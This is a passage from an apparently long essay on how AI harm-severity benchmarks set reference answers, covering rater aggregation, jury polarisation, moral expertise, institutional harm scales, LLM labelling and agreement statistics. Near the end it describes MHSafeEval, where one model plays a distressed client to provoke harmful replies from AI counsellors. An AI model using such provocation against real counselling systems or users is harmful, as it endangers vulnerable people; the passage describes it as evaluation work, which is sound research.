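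We also can't tell from the pattern of agreement whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. If we swapped the true yeses and noes and changed each rater's error rates to match, the model would fit equally well. Skorski and Landowska settle this with a weak assumption that raters are more often right than wrong. That is reasonable when people are spotting values in a text. For severity, it assumes that there is a correct answer and that people tend to find it, which a moral sceptic would dispute.

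They then compared language models with the human raters. The models typically ranked among the top 25% of raters. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral values in the texts, while people missed 52.7%, but people gave fewer false alarms (10.1% against 16.1%). The researchers measured these rates against the estimated answers, which they had produced with each model included as an extra rater. The news passages had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so a model's own answers may have had considerable influence on what counted as correct there. The researchers also had an independent expert check some texts in which the AI found more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the AI in most cases.

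Designers could use the same kind of model for severity by replacing yes-or-no answers with levels of harm. The result would be the level that best explains the raters' answers, assuming that every harm has a true level and every rater reports it with errors. If two groups of raters have different values, the model may treat one group's values as errors.

### Letting the raters talk

All these methods combine answers that people gave separately. Raters could instead discuss a case and agree on a rating, which would at least let someone point out a fact or argument the others had overlooked.

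Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested this in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, a follow-up, also supported by Exxon, to their Texas research on punitive damages. They recruited 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. Each jury considered one of fifteen personal injury cases. Jurors watched a video, read the case and wrote down their own judgements, then had half an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. They gave a punishment rating from 0 to 8 and an award in dollars. As in Texas, the rating was for punishment, not for how bad the injury was.

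Discussion pushed the ratings towards the ends of the scale. The table shows average ratings, and its award figures are averages of the median awards in each case.

| Cases, grouped by size of award | Rating, individuals | Rating, juries | Award, individuals | Award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest five | 5.06 | 5.36 | $750,000 | $3,700,000 |
| Middle five | 4.41 | 4.81 | $380,000 | $800,000 |
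| Lowest five | 1.84 | 1.54 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

Psychologists call this shift group polarisation. The dollar awards also became much harder to predict. Their standard deviation was about $14.1 million for juries, against $2.7 million for the median awards of the same jurors before they talked. Schkade and colleagues attribute most of the increase in spread to higher awards, which vary more on a scale with no upper limit, and little of it to random differences between discussions.

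The verdicts of different sets of juries on the fifteen cases had a correlation of .69 for punishment ratings and .24 for dollar awards. Differences between cases explained 53% of the variation in juries' ratings and 34% of the variation in individuals' ratings. Each jury had six people, and averaging six separate ratings would also have removed some of the noise, so the higher percentage for juries doesn't show that talking helped.

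Schkade and colleagues describe two explanations for polarisation. People may adjust their views to compare well with the rest of the group, for instance by being a little tougher on a reckless company than everyone else. Or they may hear more arguments for the side most of them already favour. Only the second explanation gives us any reason to trust the new rating, if the arguments are good, but a group that starts out leaning one way will hear an unbalanced selection of them.

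The experiment shows that agreement after a discussion isn't strong evidence of truth, since what a group agrees on can depend on its members' initial views. It doesn't show that the juries were wrong to become harsher or more lenient. As Schkade and colleagues acknowledge, showing that would require an independent theory of what the awards should be.

Groups drawn equally from two extremes tend to move towards the middle instead. The ten raters of the messages case might therefore settle near 55 after a discussion. They may have found a better answer, or they may have compromised to end the discussion. Designers could help distinguish the two by asking for private ratings and reasons before and after the discussion, and by not requiring the group to reach a verdict.

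### Whose ratings count?

The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose the two camps in the messages case represent two groups in a population, with average ratings of 30 and 80. If a share *q* of the raters comes from the second group, the mean is 30 + 50*q*. A sample with 20% from that group gives 40, and one with 80% gives 70. Recruiting more people from the same website makes the mean more precise, but it doesn't establish what *q* should be.

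Sometimes the choice of population hardly matters. Schkade and colleagues used ten of the same cases in Texas and Arizona, and the two samples' punishment ratings ranked them in nearly the same order, with a correlation of .90. In Arizona, men's and women's average ratings correlated at .99. Correlations between ethnic groups were a little lower, from .81 to .92.

Judgements of offensive speech seem to depend more on who is asked. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues report in *Annotators with Attitudes* that how toxic people find a text can vary with their identity and beliefs. In the hate speech data, a comment targeting Black people would tend to get higher labels if more of the raters were Black. Sachdeva and colleagues also cite research that found that Mechanical Turk workers were disproportionately white and male, so a benchmark that recruits whoever is available there already gives some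 groups more weight.

A representative sample would remove that imbalance and better estimate what, for example, Canadian adults think. It may also make the value a more legitimate basis for rules that Canadians have to follow, since each of them would have had an equal chance of being asked. But as Clausen and colleagues noted, even a perfectly representative sample doesn't by itself supply correct moral answers. Similarly, winning a fair election gives a candidate the right to govern but doesn't prove that she was the best choice.

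Designers also have to decide which population the sample should represent. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. Even if the feedback represents the customers perfectly, the change helps most of them only slightly and seriously harms the few who needed the information.

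A representative sample of adults rating harms to wheelchair users will consist mostly of people who have never used a wheelchair. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* that raters who identify with the people discussed in a comment can provide more nuanced ratings than random raters. Benchmark designers might give the ratings of such people extra weight because they know more about the harm's effects or because they suffer it.

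These reasons can support different weights. If wheelchair users' ratings should count for more because they know more about the harm, a better description of what happened might give other raters that knowledge, and the designers could then count everyone equally. A better description wouldn't remove the reason for the extra weight if their ratings should count for more because they bear the harm. But people can exaggerate or play down harms to their own group, so a rating from someone affected isn't automatically correct.

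## Can experts, institutions, moral theories or AI models set the standard instead?

No method of combining ratings can correct for something all the raters overlook. Benchmark designers might therefore look for a more reliable source than a crowd of raters. They could ask moral philosophers, borrow a public institution's existing scale, derive severity ratings from a moral theory, or have an AI model assign them.

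### Moral experts

Peter Singer argued in 1972 that a professional ethicist can be a moral expert, because she knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time to gather information and think. In other fields, we expect experts to decide which answers are correct. Most people have poor intuitions about infinite sets, for example, so universities rely on mathematicians rather than the public to mark mathematics exams. A philosopher who rated the case of the man reading his partner's messages might at least notice that the question confuses the harm to the partner with the man's conduct.

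*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey of philosophers, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it. They widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems. Most thought philosophers are also better at judging them, but they were more divided on this. Severity ratings depend on this second skill, and philosophers are not neutral about their own abilities.

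Designers can use experts only if they can identify them. Someone who knows no meteorology can test a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but no later event shows whether a rater was right to score a betrayal at 70. Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, argues that this makes moral experts impossible to identify, even if they exist. Only someone who didn't need an expert could check the expert's answers. In later work, Cholbi adds that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for instance, only a utilitarian can be a moral expert. Designers would then have to decide which moral theory is correct before they could choose their experts.

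Feedback might help experts in some jobs. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that ethicists who advise hospitals can be specialised experts, but describes the lack of good feedback on their performance as a central obstacle. A hospital could follow up with patients and their families to see how things went after they took the ethicists' advice. Deciding which outcomes were good would again require some moral judgement, though often not a very difficult one. This kind of feedback isn't available for imaginary harms, because they have no real victims to follow up with.

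Researchers can still recognise some mistakes without knowing the right answer. How bad an act is presumably doesn't depend on what the rater read a minute earlier, so a reliable judge should give it the same rating whatever order the cases come in. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with philosophers, other academics and people without advanced degrees. Their cases included two versions of the trolley problem, one about diverting the vehicle (Switch) and one about pushing a man into its path (Push). People who read Push first judged Switch more harshly than people who read Switch first, and the order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups.

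The order also seemed to influence which principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a side effect of achieving it, which would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who read Push first. When the researchers reordered two pairs of cases in the same questionnaire, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics, it was 62% against 29%. Schwitzgebel attributes this to many philosophers making a judgement under the influence of the order, then choosing a principle to fit it.

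*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a second study, of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). This is close to a severity rating, though it concerns the act more than the harm. Across both groups, flipping the switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Since 4 meant neither good nor bad, the order moved the average rating from slightly good to slightly bad.

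Philosophers were no less affected than the others. The researchers told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the order influenced them just as much. The order effect was no weaker among philosophers who specialised in ethics, called themselves experts on the trolley problem or reported already having a stable opinion about it. Some of these subgroups were small (only 104 professors specialised in ethics), so the study could have missed a modest advantage.

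The 2015 study did not reproduce the effect of order on philosophers' principles; 59% endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. The evidence that order shifts philosophers' ratings of cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it shifts the principles they endorse.

On average, participants rated pushing as worse than flipping the switch in both orders, but the gap between the two acts shrank when pushing came first. Designers who wanted a reference value from philosophers could show each order to half the philosophers and average their ratings, which would give about 3.7 for Switch. This would stop one arbitrary order from determining the value, but it wouldn't show whether people judge the switch more accurately before or after thinking about the push.

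Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that such studies don't show that philosophers lack expertise. A layperson meets the trolley problem for the first time, while a philosopher has probably taught it for years and could report the view she already holds, so the two groups are doing different tasks. Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. Moral philosophers are supposed to build theories on the confident, stable judgements that John Rawls called considered judgements, and to discard the passing reactions that a questionnaire may mostly collect.

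Rini points out that in the 2012 study the order changed the principles of only 42% of philosophers and about a third of ethics specialists. But these figures are minimums, because they come from subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. If the order pushed some people towards the doctrine and others away from it, the two shifts would partly cancel out. The 2015 study also addressed part of Rini's argument by looking separately at people who said their opinions were stable, whose judgements should not have changed with the order.

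Horvath and Wiegmann's 2021 paper, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reported a broader test of five biases in ethicists and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier can save five swimmers by making a noise that draws a shark towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more willing to say he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. Ethicists showed no significant effect of this wording, but they were susceptible to another framing effect that philosophers and psychologists have discussed for decades. Across all five scenarios, the biases looked somewhat smaller in ethicists, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The result for the shark scenario would not have remained significant after a correction for testing several effects at once.

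In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends ethicists' use of thought experiments. He argues that expertise with a scenario requires considering it in the right context, so we shouldn't expect philosophers to outperform other people on isolated cases. This may well succeed as a defence of moral philosophy, but it doesn't justify using philosophers' ratings as the standard for a severity benchmark, which usually consists of isolated cases. Philosophers would probably be more useful for finding ambiguous questions and overlooked considerations than for rating severity.

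### Scales that institutions already use

Public institutions often have to compare very different harms, and some have developed numerical scales to do this. The Global Burden of Disease study, for example, estimates how much health the world's population loses to each illness and injury. It gives every health state a disability weight from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state equivalent to death. Someone who lives ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 loses the equivalent of two healthy years.

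The Global Burden of Disease study uses disability weights to represent the severity of health problems. These weights once came mainly from small panels of health professionals. For the 2010 edition, Joshua Salomon and colleagues asked the public instead (*The Lancet*, 2012). They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and surveyed another 16,328 online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and decided which of them was healthier.

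As with the Bradley–Terry model, such comparisons give the spacing of the health states but not a fixed zero or top. The online survey therefore also asked about health programmes. If someone thinks that protecting 2,000 people from a lifelong condition does as much for health as protecting 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness, they are treating the condition as half as bad as death, so its weight is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. The researchers used such answers to place all 220 health states between 0 and 1. Acute schizophrenia received the highest weight, 0.76.

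Each survey's results correlated at .9 or higher with the combined results of all the surveys, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was .75. The combined results include each survey's own answers, which raises the correlations a little. These are correlations between averages, like those in the Texas study of punitive damages, so they don't show that any two people agree. Still, people in very different countries seem to rank health problems similarly when they answer a narrow, clear question.

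The narrow question also makes the weights unsuitable as a general measure of severity. Respondents judged who was healthier, not whose life was going worse or who had suffered the greater wrong. Secondary infertility, meaning that someone who has had a child can't have another, received a weight below 0.01. If a surgeon deliberately sterilises a mother without her consent, she loses very little health by this measure, yet most of us would call it a terrible thing to do to her. Secretly reading a partner's messages doesn't damage the partner's health, so it would score 0. The weights are meant for comparing burdens of disease, so leaving out betrayal isn't a flaw in them.

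Police forces face a similar problem, since a murder and a stolen bicycle each add one to a count of crimes. In 2016, Lawrence Sherman, Peter Neyroud and Eleanor Neyroud proposed the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights each offence by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point for an offender without previous convictions. A murder with a starting point of 15 years counts as 5,475 days and a rape with a starting point of five years as 1,825, so three such rapes add as much to the index as one murder. The researchers use starting points because actual sentences also depend on things like the offender's record.

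Sherman and his co-authors defend the guidelines as a democratic, reliable and cheap source of weights, advantages that a panel of crowdworkers lacks. The guidelines come from public bodies that answer to an elected parliament, two analysts who use them will get the same total, and anyone can look them up.

But laws also reflect the prejudices and campaigns of their time. Until 1991, a husband in England could generally not be guilty of raping his wife, so an index based on the law of 1990 would have given such a rape no weight as a rape, though it was no less severe than one in 1992. In 2010, after a campaign that followed the fatal stabbing of a teenager, the sentencing starting point for murdering someone with a knife brought to the scene rose from 15 years to 25. The longer sentence may deter people from carrying knives, which is a good reason for it, but the harm to murder victims was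 the same before the change.

Even a perfectly just criminal sentence would depend on more than the harm done. Judges punish a deliberate killing far more heavily than a careless one, although the victim dies in both cases. Many harms also carry no sentence because they aren't crimes. For example, a manager who reads an employee's diary aloud at a staff meeting may never be taken to court.

Both scales can provide reference values for a benchmark that shares their purpose. For example, a police force could reasonably test whether a model's priorities match the crime index the force has adopted. The result would show whether the model follows the force's policy, but the force would still have to justify that policy.

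### Answers derived from a moral theory

A moral theory could make correctness much easier to define. For example, designers would ask the model how bad a harm is according to utilitarianism and grade it on whether it applies the theory correctly. Even an error theorist, who thinks that no harm is morally bad, could agree that only some answers follow from the theory.

The answers would depend heavily on which theory was chosen. Compare the man who reads his partner's messages for a year with a neighbour who ignores a woman's complaints and plays loud music every night for a month, so that she sleeps badly and feels wretched. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain would say that the neighbour did more harm, since the partner never felt anything. Someone who ranks wrongs by the rights they violate could say that the snooping was worse, because it violates a more important right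 than the noise does.

Naming a moral theory doesn't settle the order either. Some utilitarians count the satisfaction of people's preferences rather than their feelings. If the partner strongly wanted her messages to stay private, the snooping harmed her even though she never found out, and a utilitarian of this kind might agree with the defender of rights. Rights theorists can also disagree about how important a right to quiet is.

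Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers lack the reference data that such tests would need. They distinguish between predicting how a population's judgements on a question will be distributed and reaching a judgement on the question by a valid argument from the principles of a given theory. A model could predict that five of the ten raters would give the snooping a high score and five a low one, yet be unable to explain why a utilitarian who cares only about feelings would see no harm in it. Another model might be able to explain this but fail to predict the raters' scores.

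Researchers have good tools, such as questionnaires, for measuring how much people care about harm, fairness or loyalty. But Kierans and colleagues object that people who care about harm can reach opposite conclusions. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. A high score for caring about harm therefore doesn't show that a model can apply either theory. They criticise one existing benchmark for defining moral reasoning as applying principles but scoring models on how closely their pattern of concerns resembles people's.

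For the second task, Kierans and colleagues find no shared dataset that systematically records each theory's principles, how they apply in different situations and what counts as applying them correctly. Each research group writes its own. A model may then do well on one group's version of consequentialism and badly on another's, and nobody can tell whether the model or the test is responsible. They recommend that specialists in several ethical traditions help to build common datasets. Cholbi's credentials problem is less serious here because checking whether a conclusion follows from a theory is much easier than checking whether it is true, and a utilitarian and a Kantian can check each other's work.

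Such datasets would probably contain more verdicts than severity scores. We can use theories that consist mainly of duties and prohibitions to judge which acts are wrong, but often not how much worse one wrong is than another. Utilitarians compare amounts of well-being, but someone still has to estimate how much a month of bad sleep reduces it.

Designers who didn't want to choose one moral theory might average the answers from several. They would need a common scale for, for example, suffering and rights violations. They would also have to decide how much weight each theory deserves, which is another moral question.

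### Severity labels from AI models

An AI model can label far more cases than people can. The PluriHarms team generated 62,612 prompts, and a hundred human ratings for each would have come to more than six million. A model also doesn't get tired or bored, and designers can rerun it whenever the benchmark changes.

In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3 to write a prompt at each harm level. A prompt's level is therefore the one requested, not a rating of the finished prompt. The levels had a rank correlation of .59 with people's average ratings.

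If both the levels and the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of .59 means that the two would put about 70% of randomly chosen pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Inconsistent raters are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because averaging over a hundred people removes much of their random error. The choice of prompts probably explains some of it. Most prompts have middling levels, which are close together and easy to put in the wrong order, so a sample with more extreme cases would probably have given a higher correlation.

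Li and colleagues describe the levels as calibrated, but a rank correlation measures only agreement in order. It can't show that a prompt at 0.6 is as harmful as people would take 0.6 to mean. The correlation of .59 is good enough for choosing a varied set of prompts, but it would be a poor basis for treating the levels as the right answers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, report much closer agreement. They studied how language models judge a person who has done several good or bad things, so they needed a rating for each act. A language model assigned 229 acts to five levels, from −2 (worst) to +2 (best). Poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer was rated −2, punching a friend in an argument −1, drinking orange juice in the gym 0, returning a lost wallet +1, and running into a burning building to save a stranger +2.

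Three people then rated all 229 acts without seeing the model's labels, and Zhang and colleagues used the median rating as the human answer. The model's label matched the median for 207 acts (90.4%) and was within one level of it for 228 (99.6%). The raters also agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .948, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

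The paper gives separate figures for the acts on which all three raters agreed, so we can work out the rest by subtraction.

| Acts | Number | Model matched the human median |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters agreed | 191 | 187 (98%) |
| Raters disagreed | 38 | 20 (53%) |
| Total | 229 | 207 (90%) |

The model was reliable on the easy acts but matched the median rating on only about half of the acts that divided people. It missed the rest by one level. Its only larger error was on an act on which the three people agreed.

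Agreement was also easier than in PluriHarms. The model and the raters worked from the same definitions of the five levels, whereas raters in PluriHarms had one example at each end of the scale and otherwise used their own values. Zhang and colleagues also added 80 acts chosen to be extremely good or extremely bad. Because the scale runs from heroism to cruelty, labellers can largely agree just by telling good acts from bad ones.

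This matters for the paper's most impressive figure, a weighted kappa of .969 between the model and the human median. This statistic squares the size of each miss, so a miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one. It then compares the total with what chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared miss / average squared miss expected by chance)

The model missed 21 acts by one level and one by more. If that last miss was by two levels, the average squared miss was 25/229, or about 0.11. For kappa to be .969, the average expected by chance must be about 3.5. This is large because chance ratings would often put heroes among the villains. If a benchmark instead contained only wrongs, half at −1 and half at −2, chance would produce an average squared miss of 0.5. A model that missed one act in ten by one level, about the same rate as before, would then have a kappa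 of only 1 − 0.1/0.5, or .8.

The labels have only two levels for wrongs, so they also can't show whether the model can distinguish a serious assault from a slightly less serious one. The model was instructed to consider the actor's intent and the victims' vulnerability as well as the harm done, so even a perfect label wouldn't measure only harm.

Zhang and colleagues sensibly used the model's labels only to sort acts into groups. When they repeated their main analysis with the human medians instead, the result barely changed. Other designers who rely on machine labels could do the same check.

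### Models marking models

If a model's own labels serve as the answer key, it can get a perfect score just by repeating itself. Using a different model as the labeller prevents this, but the benchmark still rewards agreement with the labeller, including its mistakes. Suppose the labeller is right about 90 items out of 100. A model that is right about all 100 will score 90, while a model that makes exactly the labeller's ten mistakes will score 100. A developer who trains a new model to raise its score will therefore teach it those mistakes too.

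Models from different companies can easily share mistakes, because they train on much of the same text. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, ten models from nine providers compared people who had each done two things, and the models' rankings correlated at .939 on average. In five of the comparisons, one person had done something heroic and also committed a minor wrong, while the other had done two small kindnesses. All ten models' rankings favoured the same person in each of these comparisons. Among 25 human participants, only 62% of choices agreed with the models.

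If one of the ten models' answers had been used as the key for those five comparisons, the other nine models would have scored five out of five, and a typical human about three. We don't know whether the humans were right, but the models' agreement is no evidence that the models were, because similar training may have given them all the same preference for heroes.

Better models won't solve this by themselves. Kierans and colleagues cite evidence that people perceive language models as comparable to expert ethicists. Even if a model does judge harms better than we do, we face the credentials problem again, because we would still need a way to check its severity ratings.

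Checking machine labels against human ratings avoids the circularity of using AI to judge AI, but the labels then become cheap estimates of what people would say, and are only as trustworthy as the ratings behind them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three raters were enough to show that the labels were usually close to human opinion, but far too few to show what a larger population thinks about the 38 acts on which they disagreed. Designers could let a model label the cases on which people reliably agree and pay people to rate the others, but they would first need enough human ratings to find out which cases those are.

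## What does rater disagreement do to a benchmark's scores?

A model that predicted exactly how severe people on average consider each harm would still fall short of a perfect score on most benchmarks, because the designers compare its answers with those of a small sample of raters. If the three raters of an item are unusually strict about it, the model loses points for giving the average answer.

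### How high can a score go?

The noise ceiling is the highest expected score that any predictor could achieve, given the unreliability of the ratings. To calculate it, we can treat each rating as the sum of *T*, the average rating that the whole population would give the item, and *E*, the rater's departure from that average. We assume that raters' departures are unrelated to *T* and to each other.

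The reliability of one rater, *r*, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from *T*:

*r* = var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*E*))

If *T* has a standard deviation of 30 points across the items and *E* has one of 40, then *r* = 900/(900 + 1,600) = .36.

Averaging *k* raters leaves *T* as it was and divides the variance of *E* by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*E*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

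With three raters, this is .63. Psychologists call it the Spearman–Brown formula.

A perfect predictor answers *T* for every item. Its correlation with the raters' average is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. The raters' departures from *T* are unrelated to *T*, so the covariance is var(*T*), and the correlation simplifies to the standard deviation of *T* divided by that of the average. This is the square root of the average's reliability. With three raters, the reliability is .63, so the ceiling on a predictor's correlation is √.63, or .79.

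Real ratings can be about this noisy. In the Texas study of punitive damages, the outrage ratings of simulated twelve-person juries correlated at .87, which implies a reliability of about .36 for one person's ratings.

| Raters per item | Reliability of their average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .36 | .60 |
| 3 | .63 | .79 |
| 12 | .87 | .93 |
| 30 | .94 | .97 |

These figures are approximate, because the juries used medians and the formula is for means. The difference hardly matters for ratings, where the formula predicts .94 for juries of 30 and the simulation gave .95. For dollar awards, the formula predicts .64 but the simulation gave .80, so designers shouldn't rely on it for such skewed answers.

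A model's score of .75 is almost at the ceiling when each item has three raters, but well below it when each has thirty. Dividing the score by its ceiling estimates the model's correlation with *T* itself, which is about .95 in the first case and .77 in the second. A model can also score above the ceiling, either by luck on a small set of items or because it has learned the quirks of these particular raters.

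The same arithmetic explains why models often seem to outdo people. One rater's answers would correlate with the average of three other raters at only √.36 × √.63, or about .48. A model whose answers correlated with that average at .70 would predict it far better than a typical rater does, but it could do so by predicting typical answers, without having better moral judgement. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* reports a similar effect of averaging. GPT-4o's ratings of how depressed patients were agreed better with the average of three human ratings than with any one rater's.

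Researchers can estimate reliability from their own data by splitting the raters. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* describes this method for ratings of how strongly people associate colours with concepts. The researchers divided the participants at random into two groups, averaged each group's ratings and correlated the averages. They then applied the Spearman–Brown formula, because each group had only half the participants, and repeated the procedure 500 times. They took the resulting reliability as the ceiling, but a perfect predictor could do better. If the reliability is .87, it could reach a correlation of .93, the square root of .87.

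The ceiling depends on the items as well as the raters. If the same raters judged only burglaries, whose severities had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 30, the ceiling for three raters would drop from .79 to about .40. This is because the burglaries would be harder to tell apart, even if the raters were just as careful.

The ceiling also doesn't limit moral insight. If nearly everyone underrates the suffering of chickens, *T* includes that mistake, and a model that avoided it would score lower than one that made it.

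### Right order, wrong numbers

A model's ratings can also correlate perfectly with people's and still be far from them. Suppose people's average ratings of five harms are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and a model's ratings are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The correlation is 1 because the model's ratings rise in a straight line with people's, but they are off by 18 points on average. If a company removed every post rated 65 or higher, it would remove two of the five using people's ratings and none using the model's.

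Researchers can catch such errors with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The version for absolute agreement estimates the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from differences between items. The ICC falls if one rater scores higher overall than another or spreads scores more widely, because this adds variation that doesn't come from the items. For the five harms, the ICC is only about .53.

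The average error can mislead in the opposite way. If people rate five harms 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, a model that answers 50 every time is off by an average of only 1.2 points, even though it can't tell any of them apart.

The best-known result in this field comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with people's on 464 scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. After receiving 16 scenarios as examples, the model gave ratings that correlated at .95 with people's average ratings.

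Dillion and colleagues called this "just one anecdote" and pointed out where GPT-3.5 went wrong. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model didn't, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers also warned that a model can stand in for only a single participant, because it tends to collapse people's varied opinions into one.

A correlation of .95 is easier to reach when the scenarios include both good and bad acts than when they include only bad ones, as severity benchmarks usually do. Suppose that half the scenarios are good acts with a mean rating of +3, half are bad acts with a mean of −3, and the ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 1. A model that identified only which half each scenario belonged to, and gave random ratings with that half's mean and standard deviation, would still get a correlation of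 .9.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study, led by Matthew Grizzard, of the same model and the newer GPT-4o. The researchers compared the models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with average ratings from 940 people. The correlations were high again, but in 52 of the 60 situations the models' ratings differed clearly from people's. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

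One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the average human ratings had 57 different values. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because averages over hundreds of people will almost always differ in their decimals, even if each person chose from a handful of whole numbers. Averaging may also explain some of the models' extremeness. If three people in four rate an act −4 and the fourth rates it 0, the average is −3, so a model that gives the most common answer will look too harsh. That model still predicts the average poorly, but it may resemble an ordinary participant more than the gaps between its scores and the averages suggest.

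Whether a model rates too high or too low also depends on whose ratings we compare it with. La Nación's *Los LLM como ChatGPT suelen priorizar los valores morales occidentales* describes a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to answer a moral values questionnaire as an average citizen of each of 48 countries, then compared the answers with those of more than 90,000 people. The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia cared about these values overall, and underestimated it for people in several other countries, including Morocco and Nigeria. A benchmark with only American raters would have shown the overestimate but not the underestimate.

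### When a few words change

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models still match people when the wording of a scenario changes. They rewrote 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios, changing the meaning of each but keeping the words similar. In one scenario, someone cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and the new version changes "shame" to "shave".

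The researchers analysed answers from 374 people in the United States, who rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They tested four models, including Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on about ten million responses from psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
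|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating for cutting off the beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. When the prisoners a campaign sought to release were changed from wrongfully to rightfully convicted, people's rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81.

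Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning. The first column of correlations proves little, because people's published average rating for every original scenario was either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A program that could answer only "good" or "bad" would have correlated with those averages at about .99, as well as the best models did. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were more extreme than people's averages on 29 of the 30 scenarios, and missed those averages by about 0.9 points.

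The correlation fell after the rewording partly because people's average ratings span a narrower range. Their standard deviation is about 1.3 for the new scenarios instead of 2.9, so errors of the same size would lower the correlation more. But the errors also grew, with GPT-4o-mini's average error rising to about 2.8 points on a scale that spans only eight. The noise ceiling can't explain this. Some of the new scenarios are bizarre (in one, an elderly mosquito misses a lift), and people disagreed more about them, but the averages are still precise because each version had nearly 200 raters.

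All these models are old, and newer ones may no longer treat shaving someone as an insult, so the results are better evidence about correlation as a score than about current systems. Newer comparisons still show differences between models and people. In *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), Mary Fetzer reports on a study presented that June in which leading language models decided which of several patients should receive a kidney. The models prioritized very different attributes than people did, and rarely expressed the indecision that people showed. Because the task was to choose between patients, the study doesn't show how well newer models rate severity.

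### Agreement that chance would produce

Percent agreement on labels such as "harmful" and "not harmful" can also be misleading, because raters will often agree by chance alone when one label is very common.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test of AI counsellors. GPT-4o-mini plays a client in distress and tries to draw a harmful response from the counsellor. Another instance of GPT-4o-mini then rates the harm from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe). A rating of 2 or higher counts as a failure.

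To check the judge, the researchers had two experts each label the same 100 dialogues as harmful or not, without seeing the AI's ratings. The researchers left out dialogues on which an expert was neutral. We can work out the counts for the first expert from the reported percentages.

| | Expert: harmful | Expert: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge: harmful | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| AI judge: not harmful | 7 | 4 | 11 |
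| Total | 82 | 9 | 91 |

They agreed on 79 of the 91 dialogues, or 86.8%. But if both had labelled at random and used each label as often as they actually did, they would both have said "harmful" about 79.2% of the time (80/91 × 82/91) and "not harmful" about 1.2% of the time (11/91 × 9/91). That is 80.4% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

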